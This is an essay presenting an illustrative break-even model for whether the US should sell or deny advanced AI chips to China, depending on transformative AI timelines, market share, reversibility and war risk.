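The US government has to approve or refuse chip exports without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. A small model can show how much the right choice depends on the arrival date and how much it depends on other factors. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), ties the choice of strategy to when transformative AI arrives and when China can make its own advanced chips. The first date matters mainly in relation to the second.

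### The break-even model

The model has five inputs:

- p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before China can replace American chips
- L is the loss from having sold, if it does
- C is the loss from having denied, if it does not
- q is the chance that denial really preserves the American lead
- s is the chance that selling really preserves American market share

Selling turns out to be a mistake if transformative AI arrives first and denial would have preserved the lead, so its expected loss is p·q·L. Denial turns out to be a mistake if China replaces American chips first and sales would have kept the customers, so its expected loss is (1 − p)·s·C. Denial does better when:

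p·q·L > (1 − p)·s·C

Solving for p gives the break-even point, above which denial wins:

p = s·C ÷ (q·L + s·C)

Take someone who thinks that losing the lead would be five times as bad as losing the market, and who doubts that sales keep customers. With L = 5, C = 1, q = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the break-even point is:

0.3 ÷ (2.5 + 0.3) ≈ 11 percent

Someone else might think that the market matters twice as much as the lead and that sales usually keep customers. With L = 1, C = 2, q = 0.3 and s = 0.7, it is:

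1.4 ÷ (0.3 + 1.4) ≈ 82 percent

These two people could agree on when transformative AI will arrive and still disagree about what to sell. The table shows what happens when one of them adopts just one of the other's numbers.

| Input swapped | Break-even for the first person (11 percent before) | Break-even for the second person (82 percent before) |
|---|---|---|
| L (5 or 1) | 38 percent | 48 percent |
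| s (0.3 or 0.7) | 22 percent | 67 percent |
| C (1 or 2) | 19 percent | 70 percent |
| q (0.5 or 0.3) | 17 percent | 74 percent |

Disagreement about L affects the answer most. Doubling L has the same effect as doubling q or halving C or s, but people's estimates of L differ by much larger factors. L has no upper limit, while the chances q and s cannot exceed 1. If the first person raised L to 100, denial would be the better strategy at any p above 0.6 percent.

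Rhodium Group observes that each camp gives little weight to the drawbacks of the policy it prefers. In the model, a supporter of denial who sets C to zero will favour denial however unlikely early arrival is. Nor would a new forecast change the mind of a supporter of sales who sets L to zero, even if it showed that transformative AI was almost certain to arrive next year.

### What the inputs might be

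Forecasts of p differ enormously. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it will arrive by 2039. AGI here means AI that can do at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical work in mainly non-physical jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If China could not replace American chips until 2039, this would make p about:

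0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent

That is already enough for the first person to favour denial. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, would presumably put p much higher, perhaps at 90 percent. To favour denial, the second person would need to give their forecast a weight of:

(82 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) ≈ 89 percent

So the first person can ignore the dispute over timelines, and the second can almost ignore it. The dispute matters most to people whose views on the other inputs fall between those two people's views.

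The date when China can replace American chips is almost as uncertain. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. But CSIS noted reports in 2025 that Huawei was aiming for volume production with its own extreme ultraviolet machines by 2027. If China could replace American chips by 2030, the expert panel's p would be well below 20 percent, and might be too low even for the first person.

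The expected arrival date also depends on how transformative AI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Recent progress has made both dates look late, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

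The value of q probably changes over time, in the opposite direction from what people usually assume. CSIS argued that China could pool enough smuggled, modified and domestic chips to let one laboratory match the largest American training runs in the near term. It expected this to stop being possible around 2030, when training a single leading model might take millions of chips. On this view, denial preserves the lead better if transformative AI arrives in 2032 than if it arrives in 2027. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic, predicting that export controls alone will largely fail to buy the United States time.

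An s of 0.7 looks too high for sales to China, because Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed. Lowering s to 0.1 would reduce the second person's break-even point from 82 percent to 40 percent.

C is hard to estimate because most of it lies in the future. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) pointed to a $5.5 billion loss that Nvidia expected from the H20 restrictions, and argued that the American market alone is too small to pay for the next generation of chips. Nvidia's actual charge was $4.5 billion, about 4 percent of what its data-centre business now earns in a quarter. After the early controls, makers of chipmaking equipment replaced their lost Chinese orders with orders from other customers within a few quarters, according to a SemiAnalysis study cited by ICLE. C can therefore be large only if the controls cause Huawei to become a worldwide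 competitor.

### Which mistakes Washington can undo

The formula assumes the choice is final, but Washington can reverse a refusal more easily than a sale, because it cannot recall chips from a Chinese data centre. It can allow sales next year that it refused this year, although some customers may have moved to Huawei by then.

That makes a temporary refusal more attractive when officials expect to learn a lot soon. Suppose that a year of sales would do 30 percent of the damage in L, because the chips stay in use for several years, and a year of denial would do 10 percent of the damage in C. If officials would know after a year which date comes first, and could then switch, the second person's break-even point for that year would be:

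(0.1 × 1.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.4) ≈ 61 percent

The first person's would fall to about 4 percent.

Officials won't learn the answer that neatly, but useful evidence may come quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would go from 27 hours to 80 in:

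3.6 × log₂(80 ÷ 27) ≈ 5.6 months

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such thresholds as automatic triggers. AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, but policy has not changed much in response, partly because people argue about what each result means.

Policymakers can also fall into the habit of extending denial, because one more year may always seem to do little harm, but ten of them add up to the whole of C. A rival industry is very hard to undo, because China will not close its new factories when Washington offers to sell chips again. Engineers who have spent a decade on Huawei's software will have little reason to go back to CUDA.

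A mistaken sale, by contrast, does less harm as time passes. An H200 sold in 2026 will be close to worthless by the early 2030s, though a Chinese company may by then have used it to build something that lasts, such as a better model or chip design. So if transformative AI arrives soon, the mistake that is hard to undo is the sale; otherwise, it is the loss of the market.

### The risk of war

Denial might also make a war over Taiwan more likely by reducing China's dependence on TSMC, as Ben Thompson fears. ICLE adds that the United States would still need Taiwan for the ordinary chips used in cars and refrigerators as well as for the best AI chips.

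Even a small effect could outweigh everything else in the model. At p = 30 percent, the first person's expected advantage from denial is:

0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.54

If a war would be ten times as bad as L, its cost is 50. Denial would then lose its whole advantage if it raised the chance of war by:

0.54 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of war, or even be sure of its direction. Selling chips could also make war more likely, by strengthening China's armed forces until its leaders expected to win. The controls cover only a small part of what Taiwan makes, so China would still lose a great deal if it destroyed the island's factories. The risk is a reason to be cautious about denial, but it is too uncertain to settle the question. Washington can also reduce its own exposure by getting more chips made outside Taiwan, without selling any to China.

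### The cost of changing course

Frequent reversals can forfeit the gains of both strategies. Suppose that Washington sells chips to China in half of all years and refuses in the other half. China gets half the chips, so the expected loss from selling is halved. But customers who expect to be cut off prepare to leave, so the United States may lose as much market share as it would under steady denial. With p at 30 percent, the expected losses are:

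| Policy | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Steady denial | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Steady sales | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Alternating | 0.59 | 1.03 |

Under these assumptions, alternating is always worse than steady denial, because it loses the same customers and also gives China chips. For the second person, it is the worst of the three policies. The assumptions describe an extreme case, since some customers would probably stay despite the interruptions.

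American policy has looked uncomfortably like this since Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

Third countries are now bearing some of the cost. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Operators that signed up Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues put the trade involved at $11 billion or more in 2026.

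The rule was meant to do some of this. But halting exports to whole countries also affects buyers with no Chinese tenants, who may look for a more predictable supplier next time.

ICLE recommends controls flexible enough to adapt as technology changes, which is sensible when nobody knows the arrival date. But customers want rules that stay the same for as long as they own the equipment. Washington could partly reconcile the two by publishing in advance what would make it tighten or loosen the rules, and by letting existing contracts run unless the customer had broken their terms. Buyers could then plan for a limit that rises when Huawei's chips improve, instead of guessing what a president's next meeting with Xi Jinping will change.

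### Four strategies and three arrival dates

The formula compares only denial and sales, and leaves out policies that treat China and other countries differently. The table below compares four strategies. "Denial" here includes caps on chip exports to third countries, like those in the AI diffusion rule. "Partners only" means selling widely to countries that accept security conditions and refusing China both chips and rented computing power. The mixed policy sells China a limited number of chips not much better than its own, denies it chipmaking equipment, and sells to partners.

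| Strategy | Arrival by 2028 | Arrival from 2029 to 2034 | Arrival in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fair: China can run fewer AI agents, but new refusals come too late to do much about who builds the first systems. | Good: controls on chips and equipment have both had time to work, and Huawei probably still can't replace Nvidia. | Fair: equipment controls may still help, but the capped countries have had years to find other suppliers. |
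| Sales to China | Poor: China has extra chips when they matter most, and customers have had no time to become dependent. | Poor: many of the chips are still running, and Beijing has probably kept its companies from relying on them. | Fair: chips sold in the 2020s have worn out, but the sales achieved little unless Beijing came to accept dependence. |
| Partners only | Fair: China gets few chips if enforcement works, but many data centres approved now won't open in time. | Good: partners have large American-equipped data centres while Huawei has few chips to export. | Good: partners' combined demand helps the United States compete with China, though some leave once Huawei can supply them. |
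| Mixed | Fair: a tight cap on numbers limits the harm, but officials may set it wrongly because they don't know China's output. | Fair: equipment controls slow Huawei, while the permitted sales relieve some of the shortage they cause. | Good: equipment controls have had many years to work, and the early chip sales no longer matter. |

These ratings are judgements. Someone who thinks Beijing would eventually tolerate dependence should rate sales to China higher in the last column, and someone who expects Huawei to catch up by 2030 should rate denial lower in the middle column.

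Selling to partners does well because it avoids much of the cost of denial. Suppose that three quarters of C comes from losing customers in third countries and a quarter from losing them in China. A policy that denies chips only to China then reduces the second person's C from 2 to 0.5, and the break-even point falls from 82 percent to 54 percent. Chinese companies will end up using some of the chips sold to partners, which makes denial less effective. But even if this lowered q from 0.3 to 0.2, the break-even point would be 64 percent, still well below 82 percent.

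The formula also leaves out some reasons to value partners. Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that no single Western market can match China's combination of a protected home market and huge production capacity, so the United States also needs its allies' demand and factories. This need matters more the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think democracies have only a "narrow window to pull ahead", which is a reason to start building now.

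The results in the partners-only row depend heavily on enforcement. If Chinese companies can rent whatever chips they want in Malaysia, the results for an early arrival would be much like those of selling to China directly. Better enforcement would also help under the mixed policy, since a cap on China's chips does little if officials can't count them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish measures that help on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Having investigators who know where the chips are helps on any timeline, while a ban on H20 sales makes sense only on some.

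### Objections to the model

One objection is that a formula like this obscures the value judgements behind its numbers. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast can reach different conclusions because they have different goals and tolerate different risks. L might include a loss of American military power, the spread of Chinese censorship or a greater danger of losing control of AI, and people weigh these very differently. The formula also counts only losses to the United States, so it leaves out harms such as Chinese patients missing out on better medical AI.

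Comparing strategies by expected value also assumes that a 10 percent chance of losing 5 is no worse than a 50 percent chance of losing 1. A cautious government might give up a lot to avoid the larger loss. But Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harm from precaution is spread out and easy to overlook. For example, nobody can count the products that a rule discouraged companies from developing.

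The best reply is that officials make these judgements anyway, and the formula forces them to say what they are. It also works in reverse. Suppose that p is 20 percent and someone accepts the second person's values of q and s. They should support denial only if the ratio of L to C is at least:

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 9.3

They can then ask whether they believe that losing the lead would be more than nine times as bad as losing the market. With the first person's q and s, the ratio only has to exceed 2.4. This comparison doesn't help someone who thinks that no commercial gain could make up for a given loss, but it shows that their position doesn't depend on a forecast.

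A more technical objection is that p is not fixed, because the strategies affect both dates. Chip sales could bring transformative AI forward by giving Chinese developers more computing power and pushing American companies to move faster. Denial could delay it, if American companies used a safer lead to slow down. But denial could also bring forward the date when China can replace American chips, by giving Beijing more reason to invest in domestic ones.

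In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, whether China races depends partly on how fast its leaders think AI is progressing. If the US government tightened controls and announced that superintelligence was two years away, Chinese leaders might believe it and start to race.

The formula can allow for some of this by using a different p for each strategy. If denial made Huawei catch up sooner, lowering p by 10 percentage points relative to sales, each break-even point would rise by a tenth, from 11 to 12 percent for the first person and from 82 to 91 percent for the second. If equipment controls delayed Huawei and raised p by 10 points, the break-even points would fall by a tenth, to 10 and 74 percent. A change of that size could change which strategy someone near their break-even point prefers, but would not change most people's preference.

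Policy also takes time to work, which limits its effect on the arrival date. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, a decision about chips in December 2026 can hardly change the date. If it arrives in 2040, today's decisions could move the date by years, but Washington will also have many chances to correct them. An earlier arrival could also be harmful in itself if nobody has made the systems safe. Both countries would bear that loss, whichever was ahead, and the model includes it in neither L nor C.
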